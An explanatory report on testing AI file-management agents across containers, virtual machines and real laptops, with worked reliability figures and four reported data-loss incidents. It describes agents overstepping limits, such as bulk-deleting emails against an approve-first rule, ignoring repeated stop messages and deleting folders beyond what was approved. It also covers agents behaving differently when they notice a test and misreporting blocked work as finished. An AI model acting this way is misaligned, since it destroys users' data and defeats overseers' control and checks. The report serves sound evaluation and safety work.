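# Testing AI agents for use on real computers, from containers to virtual machines to physical hardware

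## Containers, virtual machines and real computers as places to test an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer over many steps, running commands, changing files and operating applications until it finishes a job or stops without finishing. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands or mouse clicks, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier exchange stays in the model's input. Developers test agents before using them for real work, mostly in containers, which are small isolated environments that hold nothing of value and are deleted after the run. People then use the agents on computers with years of files, live logins and attached devices. Anyone who runs or relies on these tests needs to know how far a good result in a container justifies trusting the agent on such a computer.

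A hypothetical firm has 300 staff laptops, most running Windows and the rest macOS. It wants an agent to tidy each employee's Documents and Downloads folders by sorting files into subfolders by project and removing duplicates, keeping one copy of each file. The agent can list folders and read, move or delete their contents. Its developers built a container with 500 made-up files, 80 of them exact copies of others, and the agent left the folders in the required state in 98 of 100 runs. The firm must now decide whether to put the agent on the laptops.

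### How a test runs

Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers. The *Overview* in its documentation defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script. The instruction is the text the agent receives. The environment starts from an image, a stored file system that already contains the programs and files for the test. After the agent has finished, the test script examines the environment and writes a number, the reward, to a file.

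A trial is one attempt at a task. The software that runs the test starts the environment, and the harness gives the model the instruction and descriptions of its tools. The model responds with a command, such as one that lists the Downloads folder. The harness runs the command in the environment and returns the output, and the model then issues another command. This loop continues until the agent stops or the time runs out. The test script then checks the result. For the tidying agent, it might compute a checksum for every file, a short code that in practice differs whenever the contents differ. The trial passes if each of the 420 distinct files is present exactly once, in the right subfolder. The software then shuts the environment down and starts the next trial from the same image.

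The script checks the state of the machine because an agent's own report of its work may be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide calls the software that launches, records and grades trials an "evaluation harness". "Test runner" is a less confusing name, since the agent has its own harness. Testing an agent means testing the model and its harness together, so a firm that later changes the harness has a different agent from the one tested.

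Tests in virtual machines, which are complete computers emulated in software, follow much the same order. In *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with common scoring) for agents that operate a desktop, the controlling program starts each task by loading a snapshot, a saved state of the machine. A set-up script then prepares the task, the agent acts, and the controlling program extracts the final state and compares it with the expected one. Some results are hard to extract, so *OSWorld* (2024), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, activates certain windows or saves files after the agent's last action so that a script can inspect the result.

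Test environments need to be reset carefully between trials, because anything left behind can affect later results. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents across several operating systems, treats reset as part of the definition of the environment, because agents routinely change accounts, settings and application caches as well as files. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on old business software, gives every run a fresh Windows virtual machine and records the relevant state before the agent starts and after it stops. It keeps all changes in a temporary layer over the base image, and the test runner deletes that layer once the checks have run.

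### What each place consists of

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware, shares out memory and processor time, and carries out requests such as opening a file. A container is an isolated set of processes (running programs) that has its own file system but uses the kernel of its host, the computer on which it runs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, advises that the image from which a container starts should hold only the programs and libraries that the application needs; the host's kernel supplies the rest. Operators do not normally repair or update a running container, but destroy it and start another from a new image, so they store lasting data outside it. A laptop, by contrast, keeps applications, settings and data mixed together on one disk for years.

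Linux isolates containers mainly through two kernel features, namespaces and control groups. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017) describes how namespaces give each container its own view of processes, files and network. Process ID numbers apply only within a namespace, so two processes in different containers can have the same one. Control groups limit how much processor time, memory, disk traffic and network bandwidth a container may use. However, devices had no namespaces when Chandramouli wrote, and a process that exploits a fault in the shared kernel can escape to the host. Chandramouli therefore recommends further restrictions on the requests a container may make to the kernel.

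A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor presents virtual hardware to a complete operating system, which boots, starts its background services and shows a desktop as it would on a physical computer. NIST's *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* lists the hardware that such a system appears to have, including a processor, memory, disks and their controllers, a network card, display, sound, keyboard and mouse, and in many products USB ports. The virtual disk is usually a file on the host, so a tester can copy it or return to an earlier snapshot. Relying on snapshots limits realism, however, because on the systems that NIST describes they are unavailable when a virtual machine has direct high-speed access to the host's disk or network hardware.

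Moving from a container to a virtual machine matters a good deal for the tidying agent, because a Linux container resembles neither a Windows laptop nor a Mac. A Windows virtual machine has the recycle bin, the Windows rules for file names and locked files, and the desktop applications that keep documents open.

Testers can also run one kind of environment inside another. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) tests agents on a real Windows system, but it runs in containers inside rented cloud virtual machines so that many trials can run in parallel. "We tested it in a container" is therefore an incomplete description unless it also specifies the operating system on which the agent acted and what was on it.

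A real machine is a physical computer whose operating system runs directly on the hardware. It can have a battery, a docking station and an external drive that someone unplugs halfway through a copy. It also has firmware, the software stored in the hardware's own chips, which starts the computer before the operating system loads. A laptop in use also has its owner's history. Realism therefore has at least two parts, hardware and history, and a tester can improve either one separately. A new spare laptop has real hardware but no history, while a tester can put an invented history into a virtual machine that has no physical devices.

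| | Container | Virtual machine | Real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real commands and files on the host's kernel; normally no boot sequence or desktop | A complete operating system with its own kernel, boot sequence and desktop; virtual devices; a history only if the tester plants one | Physical devices and firmware; on a machine in use, the owner's files, accounts and running programs |
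| Cost of reset | Low: destroy the container and start another from the image | Moderate: return to a snapshot or discard the changes, by a method that differs between operating systems | High: restore the disk from a copy, then repair online accounts and firmware separately; nobody can recall a sent message |
| Reach of damage | The container's own files, any host folder that the tester has connected, and whatever the network allows; the host itself after an escape through the kernel | The virtual disk, shared folders and whatever the network allows; the host only after a break through the hypervisor | Everything on the machine, attached drives, and every service to which the owner has logged in |

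### The case for containers

Containers are useful because a developer can change one line of the agent's instructions and rerun the whole set of tasks from an identical starting state. Anthropic lists fast iteration, full reproducibility and no effect on users as advantages of automated tests, and notes that developers can run them across thousands of tasks every time they change the agent. Virtual machines share these advantages to some extent, but each one runs a whole operating system, so a computer can run fewer virtual machines than containers at once.

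The number of trials matters because a model's output varies from run to run, even from an identical starting state, so a single success is weak evidence. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of k trials succeed with probability p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a success rate of 75 per cent gets through all of three trials only about 42 per cent of the time. The tidying agent has a success rate of 98 per cent. Even if that rate carried over to the laptops unchanged, the firm should expect about six botched machines out of 300, with roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of none.

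If a fault occurs in one run out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A container host can complete 300 short runs overnight, but a technician who had to restore a physical laptop after every run would need weeks.

Containers also limit the harm an agent can do. If an agent deletes every file in its container, the tester loses only one run and still learns something from it. This protection lasts only while the container is closed off. If the tester connects a folder from the host to save time, or leaves a working password in the image, the agent can do real damage.

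It makes sense to start testing in containers, because they are the cheapest place to find basic failures. An agent that cannot sort 500 made-up files in a container is not ready for an employee's laptop.

### From a pass in a container to conduct on a laptop

It is hard to infer from an agent's success in one test environment that it will behave well in another. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) examines this problem for systems ranging from industrial controllers to agents that use software tools. It argues that a benchmark measures a narrow property in a way that allows comparison, but cannot by itself support a claim about safety in use or about behaviour outside the benchmark's protocol. The paper proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

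The firm has good evidence that its agent sorts files, but none about what the agent does with a file that another program has open. The claim "safe on staff laptops" needs evidence of both, so under the rule the firm cannot make it yet. Another 10,000 runs in the same container would narrow the uncertainty in the 98 per cent figure to a fraction of a point, but would add no evidence about open files. The rule is a convention for reviewers rather than an empirical finding. It is strict, since a tester may have decent reasons to think a particular gap is harmless, but it is useful because the tester then has to give those reasons.

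The inference can fail in four ways. First, the container can make the task easier than it would be on the laptop. In the firm's test, all 80 duplicates are copies that nothing else uses. On a laptop, two project folders may each hold a copy of the same spreadsheet because a report in each folder draws figures from it, so deleting either copy would break a report. *TerminalWorld* (2026) makes the related argument that tasks in existing tests of command-line agents often differ from what developers really do, so high scores may be a poor guide to competence at routine work. Its designers had an interest in criticizing existing tests because they were presenting a rival benchmark, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

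A container can also make the task harder. If the tidying agent runs out of memory while comparing large videos, under a limit that no staff laptop has, several trials may fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent's judgement. Faults in scoring and in the harness can also lower scores substantially. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and then 95 per cent after researchers corrected grading errors and unclear instructions and switched to a less restrictive harness.

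Making a test too hard is only partly cautious, because developers choose and adjust agents by their scores, so a handicap in the test can shape the agent that is installed on laptops. For example, if the container has no recycle bin, every deletion in it is permanent, and the version of the agent that scores best may be one that deletes files permanently without checking first.

The container may hold nothing that the agent could damage. An agent that deletes files first and compares them afterwards can get the same mark as one that checks before every deletion, as long as the final folders are correct. An agent that empties a folder not covered by its instructions also loses no marks, unless the test script checks that folder. Better scripts help somewhat. *LegacyWorld*, for example, distinguishes harmless failures from destructive ones by checking whether an unsuccessful run has left the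 records in a valid state. But a script can only detect damage to things that exist in the environment, so even repeated runs on an image without a shared drive cannot show what the agent would do to one.

Finally, the agent may recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Five hundred files that all date from the same minute, in the home folder of a user named "test", are a fairly strong hint. If a model takes more care when it notices such hints, the firm learns little from its pass rate about how it will behave in ordinary use on an employee's laptop. Moving the test to a virtual machine does not solve the problem by itself, because a Windows desktop with no browsing history and an empty mailbox reveals the test about as quickly as a container does.

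## Failures that appeared when agents met real data

In 2026 several people publicly described how an agent had destroyed files or messages they wanted to keep. Four of these accounts are detailed enough to consider whether a test in a container would have exposed the fault. Summer Yue, Nick Davidov and a developer known only as Craig had accounts or computers with features that test environments usually lack, such as a very large mailbox or links between folders, and these features helped cause the loss or made it worse. Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory to a bug that would have appeared in almost any container.

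### A mailbox too large for the context window

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI safety laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that this routine had worked for weeks on a "toy" inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages in bulk without asking.

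Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process (quoted in Willison, 2026). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Each command an agent runs, and each result it gets back, uses up some of that window. When a conversation grows long, OpenClaw compresses the older parts into a short summary, and the model continues from there, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If the summary leaves out an instruction and the harness has not stored it elsewhere, the model no longer has it.

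A small test inbox would not reveal this. Suppose the context window holds 150,000 words and each email takes up 200. An inbox of 100 emails needs 20,000 words and fits easily. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs a million, so the harness has to compact the exchange several times before the agent reaches the end. The user's instruction is among the oldest text, and each compaction could lose it.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. Yue said that before the incident she had deleted every line she could find in the agent's configuration files that told it to be proactive, and she later wondered whether she had missed one. A leftover line might have led the agent to act on its own even if her instruction had survived compaction. The summary OpenClaw wrote during compaction would help settle the matter, because it would show whether the instruction was kept. The agent later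 apologized and acknowledged breaking her rule, but the apology is poor evidence about the cause because the model wrote it after the event, in reply to a complaint.

The screenshot is better evidence of what happened next. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Windows Central reported that she lost hundreds of emails. Another comment in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, so she may have been able to restore them, but she doesn't say in the quoted posts how many she recovered.

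It is unclear why the stop messages failed. OpenClaw may have held them until the agent finished its current run of commands, or the model may have received them and carried on. The two faults need different fixes, and a log of what entered the model's input, and when, would show which one occurred. Practical ways of stopping an agent should be tested in trials on real hardware, but a tester can check for this failure much earlier by sending a stop message during a long job.

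A container test could also have exposed the loss of the instruction if it had included a mock mail server with several thousand invented messages and a script that passed the agent only if the mailbox was unchanged at the end. Assuming that compaction never started with the toy inbox, even a longer trial there could not have exposed the loss. Yue's trials had too few messages, and the large mailbox was in an online account rather than on her computer, so a complete virtual machine connected to a small mailbox would also have missed the fault.

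The firm with 300 laptops faces the same risk. Its container holds 500 files, while an employee's Documents folder may hold tens of thousands. The rule that the agent must keep one copy of each file is an instruction in the context, like Yue's, and nobody has tested whether the agent still follows it late in a long job. A firm can rely less on such instructions by limiting the agent's permissions. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done very little harm.

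### A photo folder with a synchronised copy

Also in February, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work on a user's own files, to organise his wife's desktop. The job is close to the one the firm has in mind, and Anthropic advertises Cowork for it. *Organize files across your desktop*, published by Anthropic, invites users to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away".

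In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, Davidov wrote that the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and, once he gave it, deleted a folder containing the photos his wife had taken over 15 years. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at more than 15,000. The request for approval failed as a safeguard because the agent deleted files outside what Davidov had approved.

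The only explanation of the deletion comes from the agent. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent reported that its script had run rm -rf on what was supposed to be a separate, empty folder but was actually the existing photo folder. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

The deletion was then unusually hard to undo, for reasons that had to do with the state of the machine:

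- Files that a person deletes in the Mac's file manager go to the trash, but rm bypasses it. Safeguards in an agent's own software can have the same hole. A support reply in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, explains that the editor's deletion protection covers its built-in tools but not commands such as rm -rf.
- The desktop was synchronised with iCloud, Apple's online storage. By the time Davidov looked there, iCloud had already copied the new arrangement of folders, without the photos.
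- His wife had not set up Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, so there was no separate local copy.
- Disk recovery tools found nothing. That is common with solid-state drives, where a feature called TRIM tells the drive which blocks it may erase after a deletion. Another Cursor support reply, in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, rates the chances of recovery from such drives as usually low.

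Davidov recovered the photos after Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature that keeps files for 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive. He watched tens of thousands of files load from it. This worked partly because the agent had reported its mistake promptly. Few people open their old photos every month, and a family that noticed the gap after six weeks would have missed the 30-day limit.

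A container test could have shown the deletion if the image had included a photo folder of the kind that confused the script, and if the test script had checked that the folder's contents were still there. It could not have shown the deletion spreading to the cloud, because a container normally has no synchronisation program or cloud account. The spread matters as much to the firm as the deletion itself, because if the firm's laptops synchronise their Documents folders, an agent that deletes the wrong file may also delete it from the server and the employee's other computers within seconds.

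A Linux container might also have hidden the deletion, though this is only a guess about Davidov's case. A reply in *File Provider*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, notes that most systems that synchronise files in this way use a file system that ignores capitalisation. On such a disk, "Photos" and "photos" are the same folder, while on an ordinary Linux file system they are two. A script that creates a folder called "Photos" and later removes it as unneeded would do no harm in a Linux container, but on the Mac it would delete an existing folder called "photos" and everything in it. Testers can easily check for this by running the agent on a Mac whose folder names differ from the agent's likely choices only in capitalisation.

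### Folder links in a test copy

The case reported in September involved a developer whom the agent addressed as Craig. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make 11 repairs to software that analysed historical stock options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to copy the relevant files, work on and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

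The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is an entry in the Windows file system that looks like a folder but leads to another folder. These junctions led to the live project, so the mirror did not need a copy of everything. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the project's program for building mirrors could not update an existing one, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror first. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found in the live project.

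It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the mirror and 48,218 to the live project. Yue had minutes to reach her computer. At this speed, a person who saw the first sign of trouble would have had little chance to save anything.

The accounts differ somewhat on why the script went through. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, says the agent wrote the script in Python and included a guard against following symbolic links. A symbolic link also points to another location, but Windows treats it as a different kind of object from a junction, so the guard did not apply. The second TechRadar article reports that the script protected the folders at the level of the junctions but not the folders nested inside them. A tester does not need to know which account is right, because a junction leading to a folder that contains other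 folders would expose either fault.

The script also deleted the file contents and change history that Git, the program the developer used to record versions, stored in a hidden folder alongside the project files. An index survived, so Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore the files. The developer admitted that he had not been properly using GitHub, an online service where a second copy could have been out of the script's reach. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, a Turkish report, notes that there was no firm information on how much he recovered.

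This script would probably have passed a test in a Linux container. Linux has no junctions, so whoever moved the project into the image would have had to replace them. If they used symbolic links, the script's guard would have worked, according to the Czech account, and the live files would have survived. The script would have deleted ordinary copies of the folders, as intended. It would also have passed on a new Windows virtual machine, unless someone had put junctions in it. The fault required both the Windows file system and a project that someone had set up with junctions, so a disposable virtual machine needs links between folders to resemble a used computer.

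People other than programmers who mirror their projects also have such arrangements. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that a user lost about 240 GB from a Downloads folder and other places while using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He had redirected Downloads, Documents and Videos from the C drive to the D drive because D had more space. The deletion happened after he asked the agent to move some source code to D for the same reason. The post does not prove that the redirection caused the loss, but the firm should expect to find the same set-up on some of its 300 laptops, especially older ones with small main drives.

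### A clean-up step that deleted a home directory

In Sebastien Guillemot's case in August, an agent again deleted far more than he intended, but this time the fault did not depend on anything about his machine.

Guillemot often ran several agents at once, and they kept filling his disk with gigabytes of leftovers in /tmp, the folder that Linux and similar systems use for temporary files. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) recounts asking Claude Fable to build a mechanism that would give each agent a temporary part of /tmp. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Fable then proposed logic to avoid deleting files that a running agent still needed, and that Guillemot replied that the code was too complicated. The agent then started a fresh copy of itself to review the work critically, and the review included a test of the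 deletion safeguards.

The test checked whether the safeguards would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including Guillemot's home directory, the folder for a user's personal files and settings. The safeguards refused, but the test's clean-up step then deleted the home directory without going through them. The step was presumably meant to delete something the test had created, but it used the same variable (a name that stands for a value, here a folder's path) as the test, and that variable still held the path of the home directory.

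Guillemot stopped the process too late and lost 700 GB, including a week's work. He later recovered most of his data from Git, the Nix package manager, session logs and other traces. By his account, the agent tested the sandbox by running `rm -rf` on his home directory, and the sandbox did not work. In Tom's Hardware's account, the safeguard worked but did not cover the clean-up. In both accounts, the agent tested deletion on a real home directory on a machine in use.

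Almost every Linux container has a home directory and a /tmp folder, so a single run in a container would have triggered the same bug that appeared on Guillemot's computer. But the home directory in a new container is often nearly empty, and a test script that checks only /tmp might miss its disappearance. Putting a few marker files in the home directory and checking that they are still there after the run would solve that problem.

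A similar failure occurred earlier, in December 2025, when Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis that the agent had listed three project folders in an rm -rf command and added a tilde, which the command line reads as the user's home directory. This mistake, too, can happen in any environment that has a home directory.

Guillemot needed to run the new code somewhere disposable before running it on the machine with his work on it. That test environment did not need to resemble a used computer, because the fault did not depend on his files, accounts or hardware. Yue and Craig, by contrast, could have run many container trials without seeing a failure if the containers lacked a large mailbox or a junction. When an agent destroys real data, the tests may therefore have lacked realistic machine state, or a stage of testing may have been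 missing. A firm that confuses the two may spend months building realistic test machines to catch a bug that an ordinary container would have caught on the first day.

Tom's Hardware also argues that a change of model probably contributed to the failure. Before the fatal test, Anthropic's harness had judged the script risky and switched from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. According to the article, Fable writes better code and might have noticed the reused variable. This is an inference from general ability, and nobody seems to have repeated the task with both models. If a harness can change the model partway through a job, the agent that finishes on a laptop may not be the agent that passed the test, so a tester should record which model issued each command.

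### Incident reports as evidence

Each of the four accounts began as a post by the person who lost the data. Most of the articles about them repeat these posts, so the number of articles makes the accounts seem better confirmed than they are. Craig's post has since disappeared from Reddit, and the second TechRadar article takes some of its details from an archived copy.

Incident databases add little here. The AI Incident Database covers Yue's case in *Incident 1542* (2026) and Davidov's in *Incident 1441*. Each entry cites a single press report, and the wording is suitably careful ("reportedly" and "allegedly"). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with an entry on Yue, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, but an AI system wrote the summary from press coverage. The OECD entry describes the agent deleting hundreds of emails, while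 the AI Incident Database describes it attempting to delete emails. Both entries on Yue's case trace back to her own posts, so they are not independent confirmation.

Commands, times and file counts from a log deserve more trust than a user's or an agent's explanation of a failure, though even these have mostly reached the public through the users themselves. A timestamped screenshot shows that Yue sent several messages and the agent kept going, but the explanation that compaction removed her instruction is her own. The explanation of the lost photos comes from the agent that deleted them, and a model can give a fluent account of its mistake that is wrong in an important detail. Users can also blame the agent for damage done by something else on the same computer, such as a forgotten program that regularly resets a project folder.

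These incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published a count of the times an agent tidied a desktop or rebuilt a test copy without a problem. Four losses would be alarming in a thousand such jobs but a remarkably good record in a hundred million, and the posts would look the same either way. People have a reason to write about a lost photo collection, and thousands will read it, while hardly anyone writes about folders that an agent sorted correctly.

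The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because users can only report losses they notice. All four losses here were sudden and large, and in at least two of them the agent itself reported the damage. If the firm's tidying agent deleted one spreadsheet that a yearly report depends on, the employee might find out 11 months later and never connect it with the agent. So the published cases probably overrepresent mass deletions and underrepresent small ones. They also don't show which company makes the safest agent. Claude was the agent in three of the four, but that proportion has no clear meaning without figures for how many people use each product and what they use it for.

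Testers can try out the mechanisms described in the reports. The junction case is the easiest to test. On a disposable Windows machine, the tester makes a folder containing a junction to a second folder, puts some files in both, asks the agent to delete the first folder, and checks whether the second is intact. This takes less than an hour, and the result applies to the agent the firm intends to use, even if Craig's account turns out to be entirely wrong.

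## Recording the machine state that a test leaves out

A tester who has read about Craig's loss can put a junction in a test folder, but it is harder to guess which feature of a used computer will cause the next loss. Testers therefore need a way to look for such features before an agent encounters them. Machine state is everything on or attached to a computer that can change what an agent does or the effects of its actions. Unmodelled state is the part that users' computers have and the test environment lacks.

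Test designers leave state out deliberately, because a simple starting point makes results easier to score and repeat. *AgentHijack* (2026), which builds on OSWorld, explains that each OSWorld task starts from a clean snapshot plus the files and software it requires. For one deletion task, *AuthorityLens* (2026) specifies a folder tree without symbolic links or mount points, which are places where another disk appears as a folder. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who doesn't know that the deletion test had no links may wrongly apply its result to a computer full of them. A manifest, a written record of the machine state under which a trial ran, gives readers that information.

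### Surveying laptops and marking the differences

The firm first runs a small script on a sample of laptops. The script runs under the employee's account because links, logins and permissions differ from user to user. It writes counts, version numbers and yes-or-no answers to a text file, which the employee can read before sending. It should not write file names, even in disguised form. A checksum, for example, gives little protection because anyone can compute the checksums of likely names and look for a match.

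If one laptop in ten has a certain feature, a random sample of 30 from the firm's 300 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only three laptops have it, the sample will miss all three about 73 per cent of the time. The firm should therefore deliberately add some laptops, such as the oldest ones and those in departments with unusual software. Once the script has run on the sample without trouble, running it on all 300 takes little extra work.

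The tester then runs the same script in the container. Both outputs list the same items in the same order, so an ordinary text-comparison program can show the differences. Descriptions written by two people would leave out different things. Each line of the output should hold a value, "none", or "not checked", because a blank is ambiguous. A blank for scheduled jobs, for example, could mean either that the machine has none or that the script lacked permission to see them.

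The tester gives every difference one of three marks. "Reproduced" means the tester has added the feature to the test environment. "Varied on purpose" means the tester runs the same task with different settings of the feature to see whether it matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) does this with data formats and tool interfaces. For example, it renames parameters while keeping their meaning, so a fall in the score suggests that the agent relied on the format. "Accepted as untested" means that the tester has written down a reason for leaving the difference alone, and that the firm will not claim to know how the agent handles it. This third mark is often the right one, since nobody can reproduce 300 laptops in full.

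### Choice, effect and recovery

State can influence the outcome of a job in three ways, and each calls for a different test.

Some of the machine state reaches the model as text or images, such as file names, dates, error messages and notes from an earlier session. It can change what the agent chooses to do, so the tester has to run the agent to find out how.

Other parts of the machine state change what a command does after the agent has chosen it. Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions* describes an example. Deleting a symbolic link removes the link and leaves its target intact, but opening the same link with the option to empty the file empties the target. This happens whether or not the agent knows that the link exists, so a tester can study such effects without a model by running a fixed set of commands on both machines and comparing the state of the machines afterward.

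The machine's state also determines whether a mistake can be undone. The relevant state includes backups, the recycle bin and the earlier versions of files that an online storage service keeps. The tester can check this without the agent, too, by deleting a file by hand, waiting a day and trying to get it back.

An item can belong under more than one of these headings. In a synchronised folder, for example, the agent may see that some files exist only online (choice). Deleting a file there also deletes it from other computers (effect), and the service may keep deleted files for a limited time (recovery). Recording the three separately stops a tester from assuming that the folder has been fully tested because the agent read its contents correctly.

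### Files and file-system rules

Links make one file or folder appear in several places. Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* defines a hard link as one of several paths to a single file on the same volume, and a change made through one path shows through all of them. A junction, the kind of link in Craig's project, can point to another local disk but not to a network drive. A symbolic link can point to a target that does not exist, because Windows does not check for the target when it creates the link, according to Microsoft's *Programming Considerations (Local File Systems)*.

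The tidying agent looks for duplicates by comparing contents, so it can easily confuse links with copies. If a file has two hard links, deleting one leaves the file in place under its other name. But if Documents contains a project folder and a junction to that folder, every file in the project appears under two paths. Both paths lead to the same entry on the disk, so an agent that deletes the apparent duplicate deletes the only copy.

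A Linux container can hold hard links and symbolic links but not junctions. The firm's 500 made-up files include no links. Links can affect even simple tasks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave several agents single operations such as reading or moving a file. Google's Gemini CLI succeeded in 92 per cent of tasks inside the project folder but in 63 per cent of those whose path ran through a symbolic link. Most of its failures were fairly harmless, because they came from a built-in rule against leaving the project folder.

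To record links on Windows, the script can look for reparse points, which are markers that make the file system treat an entry specially. Microsoft's *Reparse points and file operations* warns that they produce behaviour many Windows developers do not expect. SciVision's *Windows symbolic links and reparse points* shows how the command "fsutil reparsepoint query" prints a tag that identifies the type. Symbolic links and the aliases that start Windows apps have different tags, so the script can count them separately. It needs to record only the number of each type and how many lead outside the folder the agent will tidy.

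Links between files matter too. An Excel workbook that draws figures from another workbook lists its sources in a separate part of the file, so a script can count such workbooks without reading any figures. To test whether the machine treats upper and lower case in file names as different, the script creates two files in a temporary folder with names that differ only in case, then checks whether both remain.

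Windows often refuses to move or delete a file that another program has open, while Linux normally allows it. So an agent tested only on Linux has never had to decide whether to skip such a file, wait, or close the program and lose the employee's unsaved work. The script can count open documents at several times of day without recording their titles.

A container has no synchronised folders and usually has plenty of disk space. On a laptop, some synchronisation programs list files whose contents are only online, and computing a file's checksum downloads it. An agent that compares every file this way could fill the disk. This is dangerous because moving a file onto that disk from another one means copying it and then deleting the original. If the copy fails halfway and the agent's script does not notice, the script deletes the only complete version. The manifest should give the free space,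 the number of online-only files, and the date of the last backup.

### Identity, permissions and consent prompts

Containers often run commands as root, the account with full permissions, without any confirmation prompts. Employees usually have fewer permissions, and their computers show a prompt before certain actions.

On Windows, a program must ask for the user's consent before it can act with administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. A process inherits the rights of the process that started it, so an agent launched from a window that already has administrator rights can pass them to its commands without a new prompt. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* lists actions that need these rights, including installing programs, scheduling tasks, writing to the Program Files folder and opening another user's folder. If the tidying agent tries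 to schedule itself to run every Friday, it may succeed in the container but wait at a prompt on the laptop. It may also be unable to click on the prompt, which by default appears on a separate secure desktop that only Windows processes can reach, according to Microsoft's *UAC Processes and Interactions*, written for Windows 7.

On a Mac, the prompts cover the folders that the firm wants to tidy. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* lists Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes as places that an app may enter only with the user's consent. The permission depends on how the agent starts, because macOS traces a command back to the app responsible for it. For example, commands typed in Terminal run under Terminal's privacy settings, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). A command-line tool has no window of its own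 for requesting consent, so many users give Terminal Full Disk Access, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025). Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications* notes that this setting also gives access to protected data from Mail, Messages and Safari.

The same agent on the same Mac could therefore read an employee's messages when started from Terminal but be unable to open Downloads when started from its own app. An agent that cannot open a folder might report the problem, look for a way around it, or wrongly report the folder as finished. The manifest should name the program that launches the agent and state whether the user is an administrator. The Mac's settings list the permissions under Files & Folders and Full Disk Access, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains.

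The user's name can matter too, since it appears in the path of every personal file. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports that words in paths can influence an agent's decisions. A space or an accented letter in the name can also break a badly written command. The script can record whether the name contains spaces or accents without recording the name itself.

### Credentials and logged-in sessions

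*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for copying live desktops, lists what an agent may inherit on a personal computer: browser cookies, SSH keys (files that open a connection to another computer), tokens for online services and access to a company's internal systems. It also reports that containers often fail to capture browser profiles and credentials. A standard container has none of these, or only one login that the tester created for the task.

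Missing credentials can make a bad decision look harmless. If an agent tries to upload a folder to a server from a container, the command fails for lack of a login, and the tester may not notice. The same command sends the files when the agent runs it on the laptop, where the user is logged in. Sometimes a laptop has fewer working logins than a test expects, because sessions expire. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenGCUA* that the user may then have to step in before the agent can continue.

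Once a password has leaked, the firm can only replace it and hope that nobody has used it. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack, and 17 per cent of them involved leaked secrets.

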